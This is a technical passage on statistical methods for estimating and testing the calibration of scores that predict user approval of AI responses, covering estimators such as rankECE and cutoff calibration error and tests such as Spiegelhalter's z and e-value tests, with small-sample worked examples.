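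Calibration error estimates were less biased with bins holding equal numbers of responses than with bins of equal width in every comparison. Image classifiers are usually very confident, so equal-width bins put most of the examples in the top bin and leave the others almost empty. A critic of rare events would give mostly low scores, so most of its examples would fall in the bottom bin.

Roelofs and colleagues also tested a debiased estimator from earlier work, which subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance would produce. For a bin of m ratings with a positive share of y, this correction is about y(1 − y)/(m − 1). If a bin of ten has a mean score of 0.5 and seven positive ratings, the squared gap is 0.04 and the correction is 0.7 × 0.3/9 = 0.023, which leaves 0.017. For the perfect critic above, the expected squared gap and the expected correction are both 0.025, so the bias cancels.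 The corrected value for a single bin, or even the total, can be negative.

The monotonic sweep, an estimator from the same paper, chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as the positive share rises from each bin to the next. On the eight responses above, two bins have shares of 0.25 and 0.50. Three bins, holding three, three and two responses, have shares of 0.33, 0 and 1, so the sweep stops at two bins because the share falls between the first and second of the three. Higher scores should mean higher approval, so the method treats any dip as probable noise. This is reasonable for most critics, but if users do dislike some high-scoring responses, the sweep can stop too early and hide the problem.

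The sweep had about 30% less bias than the debiased estimator on the realistic simulations, but the debiased estimator was better on perfectly calibrated models. A team might therefore prefer the sweep for checking a newly trained critic and the debiased estimator for checking scores that have already been corrected. Both were clearly better than the usual equal-width binned ECE. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) still uses the sweep for all its calibration measurements of language models.

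The choice of estimator can also affect which correction a team applies to its scores. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods and checked which one they would choose using each estimator. Using the sweep led to the right method in 7 of 10 cases, while the usual binned ECE did so in 3, about as often as choosing at random. Ten cases are few, and the "right" method was the best one according to fitted curves that always rise, an assumption the sweep shares. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the usual binned ECE than for the sweep.

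Estimates from a small sample are still noisy. In another simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, miscalibration could be detected reliably with fewer than 500 samples only when it exceeded 10 percentage points.

A team that already knows the direction of the error can avoid most of these problems. If every score is too high, the ECE is the mean score minus the share of positive ratings. With 100 ratings, this estimate has no upward bias and a standard error of at most about 0.05. If the scores are too high in one range and too low in another, the team can add up the differences, reversing the sign where the scores are too low. *V-ECE* makes the more general point that the fitted calibration curve used to estimate ECE only needs to be on the correct side of each score. Where it is on the wrong side, the estimate is too low, but only slightly if the true gap there is small. The team must learn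 the direction from other ratings, because choosing the sign that best fits the same ratings would bring back the upward bias.

### Why no estimator works without assumptions

A better estimator can reduce these errors but can't guarantee an accurate answer for every critic. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a precise version of this limit for squared ECE, the average of (c(s) − s)². If the critic can give any score in some interval around a value c, then for any estimator and any number of ratings, there is a population of users and responses for which the estimator's average answer is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2. For scores around 0.5, this minimum error is 0.125, however many ratings are collected.

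Two hypothetical cases show why. In both, a critic's scores are spread continuously between 0.499 and 0.501. In the first, each response has about a 50% chance of approval, and the critic is calibrated. In the second, a coin toss made in advance for each exact score determines whether users approve or reject all responses with that score. They might approve every response scored 0.5001273 and reject every response scored 0.5001274. The true approval rate at each score is then 0 or 1, so the ECE is about 0.5 and the squared ECE about 0.25.

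In either world, a finite sample has only one rating per score, and each rating looks like a coin toss. The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so any estimator gives the same average answer in both. The correct answers are 0 and 0.25, so that average must be off by at least 0.125 in one of the worlds. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because each new rating comes with a new score.

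The second world is unrealistic, because no real user's approval depends on the seventh decimal place of a score they never see. Still, the result means that every useful estimate of ECE depends on an assumption that rules out such worlds, whether or not the team states it. Binning assumes that responses with similar scores have similar approval rates, and the sweep assumes that the curve rises.

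Rounding the scores makes the ECE easier to estimate. If a critic can output only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, each score eventually collects many ratings, and estimating the ECE only requires estimating eleven approval rates. Rossellini and colleagues prove that any procedure that guarantees a low ECE for every possible population must usually produce a critic with a limited number of distinct scores. However, if a critic rounds both 0.76 and 0.84 to 0.8, it can no longer rank the responses that had those scores.

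### Upper bounds with a guarantee

Sometimes a team needs assurance that the ECE is small, not just a best guess. Ciosek and colleagues provide upper bounds on the ECE that hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for any sample size. They offer two ways to rule out implausible scenarios.

One approach is to assume that the calibration curve has bounded variation. The variation of a curve is the sum of all its rises and falls, so a curve that only rises from 0 to 1 has a variation of 1. The curve in the coin-toss world has infinite variation because it jumps between 0 and 1 at every score. Given a limit on the variation, Ciosek and colleagues fit a step function to some of the ratings, with a penalty on the size of the steps. They measure the average gap between this function and the scores on other responses, then add allowances for sampling error and for how wrong the step function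 could be. Nobody can verify the limit from a finite sample, but a limit of 1 is reasonable for any critic whose higher scores mean higher approval.

The other way is to change the critic so that the assumption must be true. Ciosek and colleagues add a small random amount to every score, typically around 0.016. A given new score could have come from any of several nearby old scores, so the noise smooths out sudden jumps in the calibration curve. They can then calculate how steep the new curve could be and use that limit in the bound. On two text-classification tasks and one image task, noise of this size had almost no effect on the AUC. The bound applies to the noisy scores, so the team has to use those.

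These guarantees need a lot of data. Even with the better method, which adds noise, Ciosek and colleagues needed about ten million samples to certify the ECE to within about 0.01 or 0.02. The theoretical error shrinks as n^(−1/3). If that rate held down to 100 ratings, the margin would be nearly 0.5, and the bound would be useless. A team like the one behind Google's coding assistant, which had about 200 ratings in nine weeks, could never reach ten million, though a product that records an outcome for every suggestion might.

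Ciosek and colleagues also compared their bounds with ordinary binned ECE on four artificial calibration curves. Binned ECE was very competitive on three of them, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data they added. A team can't tell from the estimate alone which kind of curve it has, which is the reason to use a bound with a guarantee when there is enough data.

### Distance from calibration and cutoff calibration error

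Another response to the impossibility result is to measure the distance from calibration instead of ECE. This distance is the smallest average change to the scores that would make the critic perfectly calibrated. It is never larger than the ECE, and a team can estimate it without assuming anything about the curve, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. It is closely related to the smooth calibration error from the theory of cross-entropy training.

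A critic can have a very small distance from calibration and still lead to terrible decisions. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, a critic scores 75 good responses at 0.749 and 25 bad ones at 0.751. Users approve all of the good ones and none of the bad ones. Changing every score by 0.001 would make them all 0.75, which is perfectly calibrated because users approve 75 of the 100, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.001. But a product that shows responses scoring at least 0.75 would show only the 25 that users dislike and block the 75 they like. The ECE is about 0.38, a much clearer sign of the problem.

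Cutoff calibration error, which Rossellini and colleagues propose as a compromise, does catch this problem. It is the largest possible value of

|E[(Y − s) · 1{s is in I}]|

over all intervals I of scores, where the indicator 1{·} is 1 for scores inside the interval and 0 for the rest. In words, pick the range of scores where the total error is largest, and divide that total by the number of all responses, not just those in the range. In the example, the interval from 0.75 to 1 contains 25 responses, each scored 0.751 too high, so the cutoff calibration error is 25 × 0.751/100 = 0.19.

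To estimate it without choosing bins, a team sorts its ratings by score, adds up rating minus score over runs of neighbouring responses, and finds the run whose total is furthest from zero. For the eight responses above, that run goes from a score of 0.4 to 0.7, and its total is −2.2. Dividing 2.2 by the total number of responses, eight, gives an estimate of 0.275.

Cutoff calibration error can be much smaller than ECE when scores alternate between too high and too low. If the scores are 0.2 too high in one narrow range, 0.2 too low in the next, and so on through 50 equally common ranges, the ECE is 0.2. Errors in neighboring ranges cancel, so the net error over any interval is at most the error from one range, and the cutoff calibration error is 0.2/50 = 0.004. A real critic is unlikely to have this pattern of errors.

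Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with 95% probability, the estimate is within about 22/√n of the true value. This bound is very loose, since at 100 ratings it allows an error of more than 2 in a quantity that can't exceed 1. The actual error is far smaller, but the estimate is biased upward, because searching for the worst interval favors intervals where chance has inflated the error. For the perfect critic with 100 ratings and scores near 0.5, the expected estimate is about 0.075, which is better than the 0.12 from ten bins but still well above the true value of zero.

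### Comparing neighbouring scores with rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, an estimate of squared ECE that avoids both bins and the upward bias. Suppose two users independently rate responses with the same score s, giving ratings Y and Y′. The expected value of (Y − s)(Y′ − s) is (c(s) − s)², the squared gap between the true approval rate c(s) and the score. The random variation in the two ratings is independent, so it averages out of the product. Squaring the error of a single rating would not work, because the (Y − s)² term also includes the variance of the rating, which does not average out.

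Two ratings at exactly the same score are rare, so Chatterjee and Barber use neighbours. They sort the responses by score, multiply each difference between rating and score by the next one, add up the products, and divide by n:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (Y_i − s_i)(Y_{i+1} − s_{i+1}).

For the eight responses, the seven products are −0.14, −0.28, 0.20, 0.30, 0.42, −0.14 and 0.02. They add up to 0.38, so rankECE is 0.38/8 = 0.0475. Its square root, 0.22, is on roughly the same scale as ECE. The positive products in the middle come from the four neighbouring responses that the critic scored too high. Eight ratings are too few to conclude anything, since rankECE for a perfectly calibrated critic with the same scores would often vary by 0.07 in either direction.

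When responses have the same score, as they will if a language model writes its scores as round numbers, their order is arbitrary. Chatterjee and Barber average over all possible orders and give a simple formula for the result.

The expected value of rankECE lies between zero and the true squared ECE. With at least four ratings, it is zero only if the critic is perfectly calibrated. It can be too low because neighbours with slightly different scores may have different gaps c(s) − s. With n ratings, the shortfall is at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the variation of the gap. In the coin-toss world, V is infinite and rankECE misses the miscalibration, which is consistent with the impossibility result. For a rising calibration curve, V is at most 2, so the shortfall with 100 ratings is at most 0.03. That can still be a large error, because an ECE of 0.1 corresponds to a squared ECE of only about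 0.01.

Chatterjee and Barber compared rankECE with binned estimates of squared ECE on nine artificial calibration curves and on four language models that classify Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. For the reviews, they treated the estimate from 50,000 examples as the true value and drew samples of 100 to 10,000. RankECE was usually closer to the true value. The binned estimates depended heavily on the number of bins. Ten bins worked well for two of the models but gave inconsistent results for the other two, and one bin per 20 ratings gave estimates that stayed too high. These comparisons mainly concern averages over many samples, where rankECE is strongest.

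RankECE removes the bias, but its estimate from a single small sample is still noisy. For a calibrated critic with scores near 0.5, it has a standard deviation of about 0.25/√n, or 0.025 with 100 ratings. A critic whose scores were all off by 0.16 would have a squared ECE of about the same size, so a team with 100 ratings cannot distinguish moderate miscalibration from chance. However, rankECE's behaviour under perfect calibration is simple enough to support a formal test.

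### Estimates that guarantee good decisions

Rossellini and colleagues call a measure testable if it is easy to estimate, and actionable if a low value guarantees that the team can act on the scores. An ideal measure would be both. ECE is actionable because it limits how much a team could gain from any relabelling, a function that replaces each score with another before the team applies its cutoff. The distance from calibration is testable but not actionable.

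*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can be both fully testable and fully actionable if the team acts on the exact score, again because scores in a sample don't repeat. Even with a perfect critic, someone could relabel each score in hindsight to match the one rating it received, and so make perfect decisions on that sample. A measure that covers every possible relabelling includes this large improvement, however many ratings there are. To get round the result, researchers have either limited the relabellings or changed how the team uses the score.

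Cutoff calibration error takes the first approach. Rossellini and colleagues prove that relabelling the scores without changing their order can improve a decision by at most twice the cutoff calibration error. They argue that other relabellings are unrealistic, because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain was between 20% and 50%. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) determine which other sets of relabellings a team could allow. The relabelling can go up and down, as long as it crosses any given cutoff only a limited number of times. Allowing every smooth relabelling makes the measure impossible to estimate, because a smooth function can cross a cutoff any number of times.

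The stretched critic is overconfident, and changing its scores of 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.4 corrects this without changing their order. Bairaktari and colleagues therefore seem too harsh when they object that order-preserving relabellings cover only a general upward or downward bias, and not overconfidence. Their better argument is that limiting the relabellings means assuming something about the critic's errors that is hard to verify, whereas a team controls how it uses the scores.

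They therefore have the team round each score before acting on it. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), rounds each score at random to one of the two nearest points on a grid and approximates how much the best relabelling of the rounded scores could improve any decision. The grid spacing is about as large as this loss, so a worse-calibrated critic gets a coarser grid. If the team rounds its scores in the same way, no relabelling of its decisions could gain more than four times the SCDL, on a scale where results range from 0 to 1. In simulations where the best relabelling did not preserve the order of the scores, SCDL still tracked the possible gain, while cutoff calibration error did not.

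| Measure | Relabellings that can't help much if the measure is low | How fast the estimation error shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | all | not at all in the worst case |
| Binned ECE, about n^(1/3) bins | all, if the team rounds scores to the bins | n^(−1/3) |
| Distance from calibration | none | n^(−1/2) |
| Cutoff calibration error | those that keep the order | n^(−1/2) |
| rankECE | those that change direction only a few times | n^(−1/2), for squared error |
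| SCDL | all, if the team rounds scores to the grid | nearly n^(−1/2) |

The newer measures have better rates, but those rates describe large samples. Chatterjee and Barber prove that no order-preserving relabelling can improve a decision by more than √(rankECE + 16/n). Even if the true value of rankECE were zero, this limit would be 0.04 with 10,000 ratings and 0.40 with 100. Cursor's simplified reward for an accepted suggestion was 0.75, so a guarantee that allows a loss of 0.40 per suggestion is too weak to be useful.

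## Testing calibration with a few dozen to a few hundred ratings

A team with 100 ratings can check whether those ratings are plausible for a calibrated critic, although it can't measure the ECE precisely. A statistical test works out how much the ratings would vary by chance if every score were the true probability of approval. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the team's. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as evidence of miscalibration, so about one calibrated critic in twenty fails the test by chance. The power of a test is the chance that a miscalibrated critic fails it. A test aimed at one kind of error can reach high power with far fewer ratings than a test that covers every kind.

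### Comparing total score with total approvals

If the critic is calibrated, the scores of the rated responses add up to the expected number of positive ratings. The mean check compares this total with the actual number. A rating that is positive with probability s has a variance of s(1 − s), so

z = Σ(Y_i − s_i) / √(Σ s_i(1 − s_i))

approximately follows a standard normal distribution, and a value beyond ±1.96 has a p-value below 5%.

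Suppose 100 responses all score 0.70 and users approve 60 of them. If the scores are calibrated, the expected number of approvals is 70 and the variance is 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21, so z = (60 − 70)/√21 ≈ −2.2. The two-sided p-value is about 0.03, which is fair evidence that the scores are too high.

The number of ratings a team needs depends on the gap it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d between the average score and the approval rate, it is about

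n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s(1 − s) / d²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Near a score of 0.7, a 10-point gap takes about 165 ratings and a 5-point gap about 660. With 100 ratings, a team would miss a 10-point gap about 40% of the time.

When positive ratings are rare, the normal distribution is a poor approximation, but an exact calculation can be easy. Meta's P[Love] scores averaged 0.0221. If they were right, the chance of seeing no hearts in 200 messages would be at most (1 − 0.0221)²⁰⁰, or 1.1%. At the live rate of 0.1%, 82% of such samples contain no hearts, so 200 messages would usually expose the error. Checking a corrected score of 0.001 would take far more messages. Detecting even a 50% error in it with 80% power would take about 31,000 randomly chosen messages.

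The formula for z also assumes that the ratings are independent. Suppose the 100 ratings came from 20 users who gave five each, and that errors for the same user had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and z would shrink from −2.2 to −1.6 and no longer be significant. A team with few raters should adjust the variance for this correlation or use one rating per user.

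The mean check misses errors that cancel. The stretched critic from the first worked example scores 50 responses at 0.9 and 50 at 0.3, and users approve 40 of the first group and 20 of the second. The scores sum to 60, the same as the number of approvals, so z is zero.

### Checking the intercept and slope

The statistician David Cox proposed a check in 1958 that catches this error. The team fits a straight line to the log-odds of approval,

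ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b · ln(s/(1 − s)),

by logistic regression. A calibrated critic has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too moderate. Uncorrected oversampling leaves the slope at 1 and changes only the intercept, which for P[Love] would be −4.71.

The likelihood-ratio test measures how much better the fitted line fits the ratings than the original scores do. Its statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and a value above 5.99 has a p-value below 5%. For the stretched critic, the fitted intercept is 0.09 and the slope is 0.59, which gives a statistic of 6.7 and a p-value of 0.035. The statistic also equals twice the number of ratings times the calibration part of the log loss (0.033 for this critic), because the line passes exactly through both groups' approval rates.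 Detecting an error of this size with 80% power takes about 145 ratings.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, call an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 "weak calibration", because a critic can have both and still give wrong scores. Suppose a third of responses score 0.3, a third 0.5 and a third 0.7, and the true approval rates are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.75. The best-fitting line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 exactly, even though the middle scores are ten percentage points too high and the others five points too low. More ratings would not make the intercept and slope reveal these errors, because the errors don't follow a straight line in the log-odds.

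### Spiegelhalter's z

Another check, named after the statistician David Spiegelhalter, compares the critic's Brier score with the value it should have if the scores are right. For one response, the expected squared error is s(1 − s), and the difference between actual and expected squared error simplifies to

(Y − s)² − s(1 − s) = (Y − s)(1 − 2s).

Adding this up over all responses and dividing by its standard deviation gives

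z = Σ(Y_i − s_i)(1 − 2s_i) / √(Σ(1 − 2s_i)² s_i(1 − s_i)).

The factor 1 − 2s is positive for scores below 0.5 and negative for scores above it, so z increases both when low scores are too low and when high scores are too high. This makes the check sensitive to overconfidence. For the stretched critic, the numerator is 4 + 2 = 6 and the denominator is 2.14, so z is 2.8 and the p-value is 0.005. This is stronger evidence than the likelihood-ratio test gives for the same 100 ratings, because Spiegelhalter's z concentrates on one direction of error.

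It can miss a simple shift. If half of the responses score 0.3 and half score 0.7, but the true approval rates are 0.4 and 0.8, the two groups' contributions cancel. The mean check would catch this error. Neither check would catch the error in the three-group example above, because the deviations cancel in both sums.

Each extra check a team runs adds another chance of a false alarm. Valentin (2026) points out in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* that ten independent tests at the 5% level give a false alarm about 40% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A team that runs both the mean check and Spiegelhalter's z would then reject calibration only if at least one p-value were below 0.025. The result of 60 approvals at a score of 0.70, with a p-value of 0.03, would no longer count as a rejection.

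### Simulating ratings from the scores

The critic's scores contain everything needed to simulate how a calibrated critic's ratings would look. This lets a team turn almost any measure of miscalibration into a test, even without a formula for its distribution:

1. For each response, draw an artificial rating that is positive with probability equal to the score.
2. Calculate the chosen measure on the artificial ratings.
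3. Repeat this several thousand times, and count how often the artificial value is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

Simulation corrects for the upward bias of binned ECE. With 100 ratings in ten bins, the perfectly calibrated critic has an average binned ECE of 0.12, and about 95% of the simulated values are below 0.18. An observed value of 0.15 is therefore consistent with good calibration, while 0.25 would be strong evidence of miscalibration. Sadatsafavi and Petkau recommend simulation whenever a sample may be too small for a test's usual formula. The method still assumes independent ratings, and it can't detect errors the chosen measure misses.

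The traditional binned test in medicine, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, uses a formula instead. If bin k has n_k ratings, O_k of them positive, and its scores add up to E_k, the statistic is

Σ [(O_k − E_k)²/E_k + (O_k − E_k)²/(n_k − E_k)].

For the stretched critic with one bin per score, the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic is 7.9, with a p-value of 0.019. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, compare the statistic with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per bin when the ratings are new, and two fewer when the same data trained the model. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) gives the version with two fewer, which suits its subject. But a team that used that version on new ratings in ten bins would reject about 11% of calibrated critics instead of the intended 5%.

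The choice of bins is a bigger problem. Henzi and colleagues tested the calibration of predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan and found that different reasonable ways of binning gave p-values from 0 to 0.91 for the same predictions. A team that tries several binnings can get almost any p-value it wants, so it should fix the bins before looking at the ratings.

### Adding up errors in order of score

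Cumulative-sum tests avoid bins. The team sorts the responses by score and keeps a running total of rating minus score. For a calibrated critic, the total wanders randomly around zero. If the scores are too high over some range, the total falls steadily there. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proposes summarizing the running total by its greatest distance from zero and by the difference between its highest and lowest points. Dividing that difference by the number of ratings gives the estimate of cutoff calibration error described earlier.

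To turn the greatest distance into a test, the team divides it by the standard deviation of the final total:

S* = max |Σ_{j≤i}(Y_j − s_j)| / √(Σ s_j(1 − s_j)).

With enough ratings, a calibrated critic's path behaves like Brownian motion, the mathematical model of a continuous random walk. S* then exceeds 2.24 only 5% of the time. This threshold is higher than the mean check's 1.96 because the path has many chances to move far from zero.

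The stretched critic's path rises by 5 over the low scores, where users approve more than predicted, and falls back to zero over the high ones. The standard deviation is √15 = 3.9, so S* is 1.3 and the test doesn't reject, although the intercept-and-slope test and Spiegelhalter's z both do. However, the cumulative test can eventually detect the three-group error that those checks miss at any sample size. The average path in that example would reach the threshold at about 4,000 ratings. Errors that alternate over narrow ranges of scores are even harder to detect, because they cancel before the total can build up.

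Sadatsafavi and Petkau improve the test by splitting it in two. The first part is the mean check, which depends only on where the path ends. The second part tilts the path so that it ends at zero, then measures its greatest distance from zero, which exceeds 1.36 for 5% of calibrated critics. Because the two p-values are independent in large samples, Sadatsafavi and Petkau can combine them into one by a standard method. They call the result the bridge test, because a Brownian path that must return to zero is called a Brownian bridge.

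In simulations with 100, 250 and 1,000 observations, the likelihood-ratio test was the most powerful when the calibration errors were linear in the log-odds, as theory predicts, but it could have little power when they weren't. The bridge test usually had more power than the simpler cumulative test, except when the only error was in the average prediction.

They also applied it to models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. A model trained on only 500 patients passed the mean check on 23,034 new patients (p = 0.49), but the bridge test rejected it (p < 0.001). Its predictions were too extreme. For patients with a predicted risk above 23%, it overestimated the risk by 8.6 percentage points on average. An overfitted critic could have the same fault, but a team with a few hundred ratings would be much less likely to detect it.

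The formulas for both tests need a reasonably large sample. Sadatsafavi and Petkau suggest that Σ s_i(1 − s_i) should be at least 30, which means about 120 ratings for scores near 0.5 and 330 for scores near 0.9. With fewer ratings, the tests reject slightly too rarely, and simulated ratings give a better threshold.

### Comparing pairs of ratings

Kernel tests look for pairs of responses with similar scores and errors in the same direction. In its simplest form for yes-or-no ratings, the statistic is the average of

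(Y_i − s_i)(Y_j − s_j) · k(s_i, s_j)

over all pairs of different responses. The kernel k is a weight that shrinks as the two scores move apart, such as exp(−|s_i − s_j|/h). If the scores in some range are too high, both errors in a pair from that range tend to be negative, and their product is positive. The width h determines which errors the test can find. With a very large h, all pairs count equally and the statistic reflects only the total error, like the mean check. With a small h, it can pick up errors confined to a narrow range, but fewer pairs contribute and chance has more influence.

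*T-Cal* (2022) proves that a test can detect miscalibration only if the approval rate changes smoothly enough with the score. It proposes a test that is nearly optimal under that condition, based on a debiased binned estimate of calibration error.

The rankECE statistic of Chatterjee and Barber resembles a kernel test that uses only neighbouring pairs. They prove that the following test rejects at most 5% of calibrated critics for any sample of at least four ratings. It rejects when rankECE exceeds

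2√(σ² ln(2/α)/n) + 2 ln(2/α)/(3n),

where α is 0.05 and σ² is 1/n times the sum, over neighbouring pairs, of s_i(1 − s_i)s_{i+1}(1 − s_{i+1}).

With 100 ratings and scores near 0.5, σ² is about 0.062 and ln(2/α) is 3.69, so the threshold is 0.096 + 0.025 ≈ 0.12. Since rankECE estimates the squared error, this corresponds to a typical gap of √0.12, or about 35 percentage points. For the test to reject, the critic would have to score responses at 0.5 when users approve about 85% or 15% of them. With 30 such ratings, the test can't reject even if users approve every response, because rankECE would be 0.24, below the threshold of 0.25.

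The guarantee is expensive because it has to hold for the worst case. Chatterjee and Barber also give a large-sample version, which uses the normal distribution and rejects when

√n · rankECE / √(average of s²(1 − s)²) > 1.645.

With 100 ratings at scores near 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.041, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 20 points. This threshold gives a false-alarm rate that is only approximately 5%, but the rate stayed under control in the paper's simulations with 100 ratings. The large-sample version of the test had about as much power as the best kernel test and ran much faster, since kernel tests compare every pair of data points and need resampling to set a threshold. Those power comparisons used a badly miscalibrated model, for which a score of 0.9 corresponded to a true rate of 0.24, so they aren't evidence that 100 ratings are enough to find ordinary errors.

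The stretched critic makes the cost of generality clear. All the results below use the same 100 ratings.

| Test | Statistic | Value needed to reject | Rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean check | 0 | 1.96 | no |
| Intercept and slope | 6.7 | 5.99 | yes |
| Spiegelhalter's z | 2.8 | 1.96 | yes |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow, two bins | 7.9 | 5.99 | yes |
| Cumulative sum, S* | 1.3 | 2.24 | no |
| rankECE, large-sample | 0.006 | 0.027 | no |
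| rankECE, finite-sample | 0.006 | 0.086 | no |

With about 100 ratings, the mean check and Spiegelhalter's z are a sensible pair of tests to start with. They test for the two most likely faults, a wrong average and overconfidence, and don't require choosing bins or other settings.

### Testing while ratings arrive

All of these tests require the team to decide in advance how many ratings to collect. If the team instead tests repeatedly as ratings arrive over weeks and stops at the first p-value below 5%, a calibrated critic would fail about 19% of the time with ten evenly spaced tests. Confidence intervals have the same problem. *CELEUS* (2026) describes evaluations of language models in which the evaluators keep updating an interval and stop when it is narrow enough, so a nominal 95% interval may cover the true value less than 95% of the time.

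Tests based on e-values allow a team to look as often as it likes. Henzi and colleagues explain an e-value as the money of a sceptic who starts with one unit and bets against the critic. Before each rating arrives, the sceptic chooses an alternative probability q for a response with score s. A positive rating multiplies the money by q/s, and a negative one by (1 − q)/(1 − s). After n ratings the sceptic has

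E_n = Π (q_i/s_i)^{Y_i} · ((1 − q_i)/(1 − s_i))^{1 − Y_i}.

If the critic is calibrated, the expected factor for each bet is

s · q/s + (1 − s) · (1 − q)/(1 − s) = 1,

so no strategy makes money on average. It follows that the chance of the total ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The team can check after every rating and reject calibration as soon as the total reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

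Suppose all scores are 0.7 and the sceptic always uses q = 0.6. Each approval multiplies the sceptic's money by 0.857 and each disapproval by 1.333. After 60 approvals and 40 disapprovals the total is 9.6, which is below the 20 needed to reject, although the mean check does reject. If users kept approving 60% of responses, the total would reach 20 after about 133 ratings. The mean check would reach significance after 81, but a team could trust that result only if it had planned to stop there.

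How much the money grows depends heavily on q. On the same ratings, q = 0.5 is on the correct side of 0.7 but too far from it, so the money hardly grows. If q is above 0.7, the money shrinks. A team that doesn't know the direction of the error can divide the starting money among several values of q and add up the results without losing the guarantee. It can also learn q from earlier ratings, as long as it never uses the rating it is about to bet on.

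Henzi and colleagues' practical version, designed for a complete dataset, fits a rising calibration curve to half of the data and bets on the other half. In simulations with 1,024 or more observations, it wrongly rejected at most 1% of calibrated models, but it had less power than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The lower power is a serious drawback for a team with 100 ratings, and a few fixed values of q are probably a better choice there. Henzi and colleagues don't consider it a problem because people often use calibration tests on very large datasets.

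The loss of power isn't always large. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) found e-values competitive with conventional tests for a related kind of forecast calibration. *CELEUS* uses the same principle to build intervals. Each interval contains every candidate value against which the evidence has never reached the threshold, and it stays valid however often the team updates it.

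### When a test doesn't reject

A critic that passes a test may still be badly calibrated. Suppose 100 responses have scores of 0.70 and users approve 66. The mean check gives z = −0.9 and a p-value of 0.38, so it doesn't reject the hypothesis that the critic is calibrated. But a standard 95% confidence interval for the true approval rate runs from about 0.56 to 0.75, so the scores could be 14 points too high or 5 points too low. With ten ratings of responses scored 0.70, the critic would pass with anywhere from five to nine approvals.

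If passing the test counted as success, a team could make its critic look better by collecting fewer ratings. With a very large sample, the test rejects critics whose errors are too small to matter. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) describe a model for predicting low birth weight that the Hosmer–Lemeshow test clearly rejected, even though its calibration curve was, as far as the data could show, very close to the diagonal. Ciosek and colleagues write that such tests are designed to decide whether a model is nearly perfectly calibrated, not to compare degrees of miscalibration.

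An equivalence test solves both problems by assuming that the error is at least as large as a chosen tolerance, such as ten percentage points, and looking for evidence against this. The team calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap between the approval rate and the average score, and accepts the average only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. The team uses a 90% interval because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for scores that are too high and one for scores that are too low.

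With 66 approvals out of 100, the 90% interval for the approval rate is about 0.58 to 0.74. Part of that interval lies below 0.60, so the team can't conclude that a score of 0.70 is within ten points of the true rate. It could conclude this with 68 to 72 approvals, but even a perfectly calibrated critic has a 41% chance of a result in that range. For an 80% chance of confirming that such a critic is within ten points, the team needs about 180 ratings, or 720 for a tolerance of five points. Detecting gaps of the same size takes only slightly fewer ratings.

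Valentin suggests a one-sided version for systems where only overconfidence is dangerous. A team that worries about showing bad responses, but doesn't mind blocking a few good ones, could test only whether the scores are too high by ten points or more. That needs about 130 ratings to reach 80% power.

These figures apply to the average score. Testing the whole calibration curve for equivalence takes far more ratings. Dimitriadis and colleagues construct a band that contains the entire curve with 95% confidence, assuming only that higher scores mean higher approval. The critic passes if the band stays within the tolerance everywhere. But the band is wide when ratings are few, because the method has to allow for every possible range of neighbouring scores. With 100 different scores, it divides the 5% error rate by 10,100, and even a bound based on all 100 ratings has a margin of about 20 points.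 Dimitriadis and colleagues say that a usefully narrow band needs at least 5,000 observations.

### Sample sizes from medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem when they check a risk model on patients from a new hospital. Their rules of thumb count events (patients who had the outcome) and non-events (patients who did not). Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, repeatedly sampled a large set of patient records to see how well the samples could be used to measure the performance of six published models. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites earlier advice to have at least 100 events and 100 non-events for reasonable power, and preferably more than 250 of each.

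The number of ratings needed to check a critic depends on how often the rarer kind of rating occurs. About 80% of ratings on Claude.ai were positive, so collecting 100 negative ratings would require about 500 ratings, and 250 would require 1,250. Google's coding assistant received about 200 ratings in nine weeks, so it would need months to reach either total. Collecting 100 hearts on Meta's chatbot would take about 100,000 messages, unless the team deliberately sampled responses that were likely to earn one.

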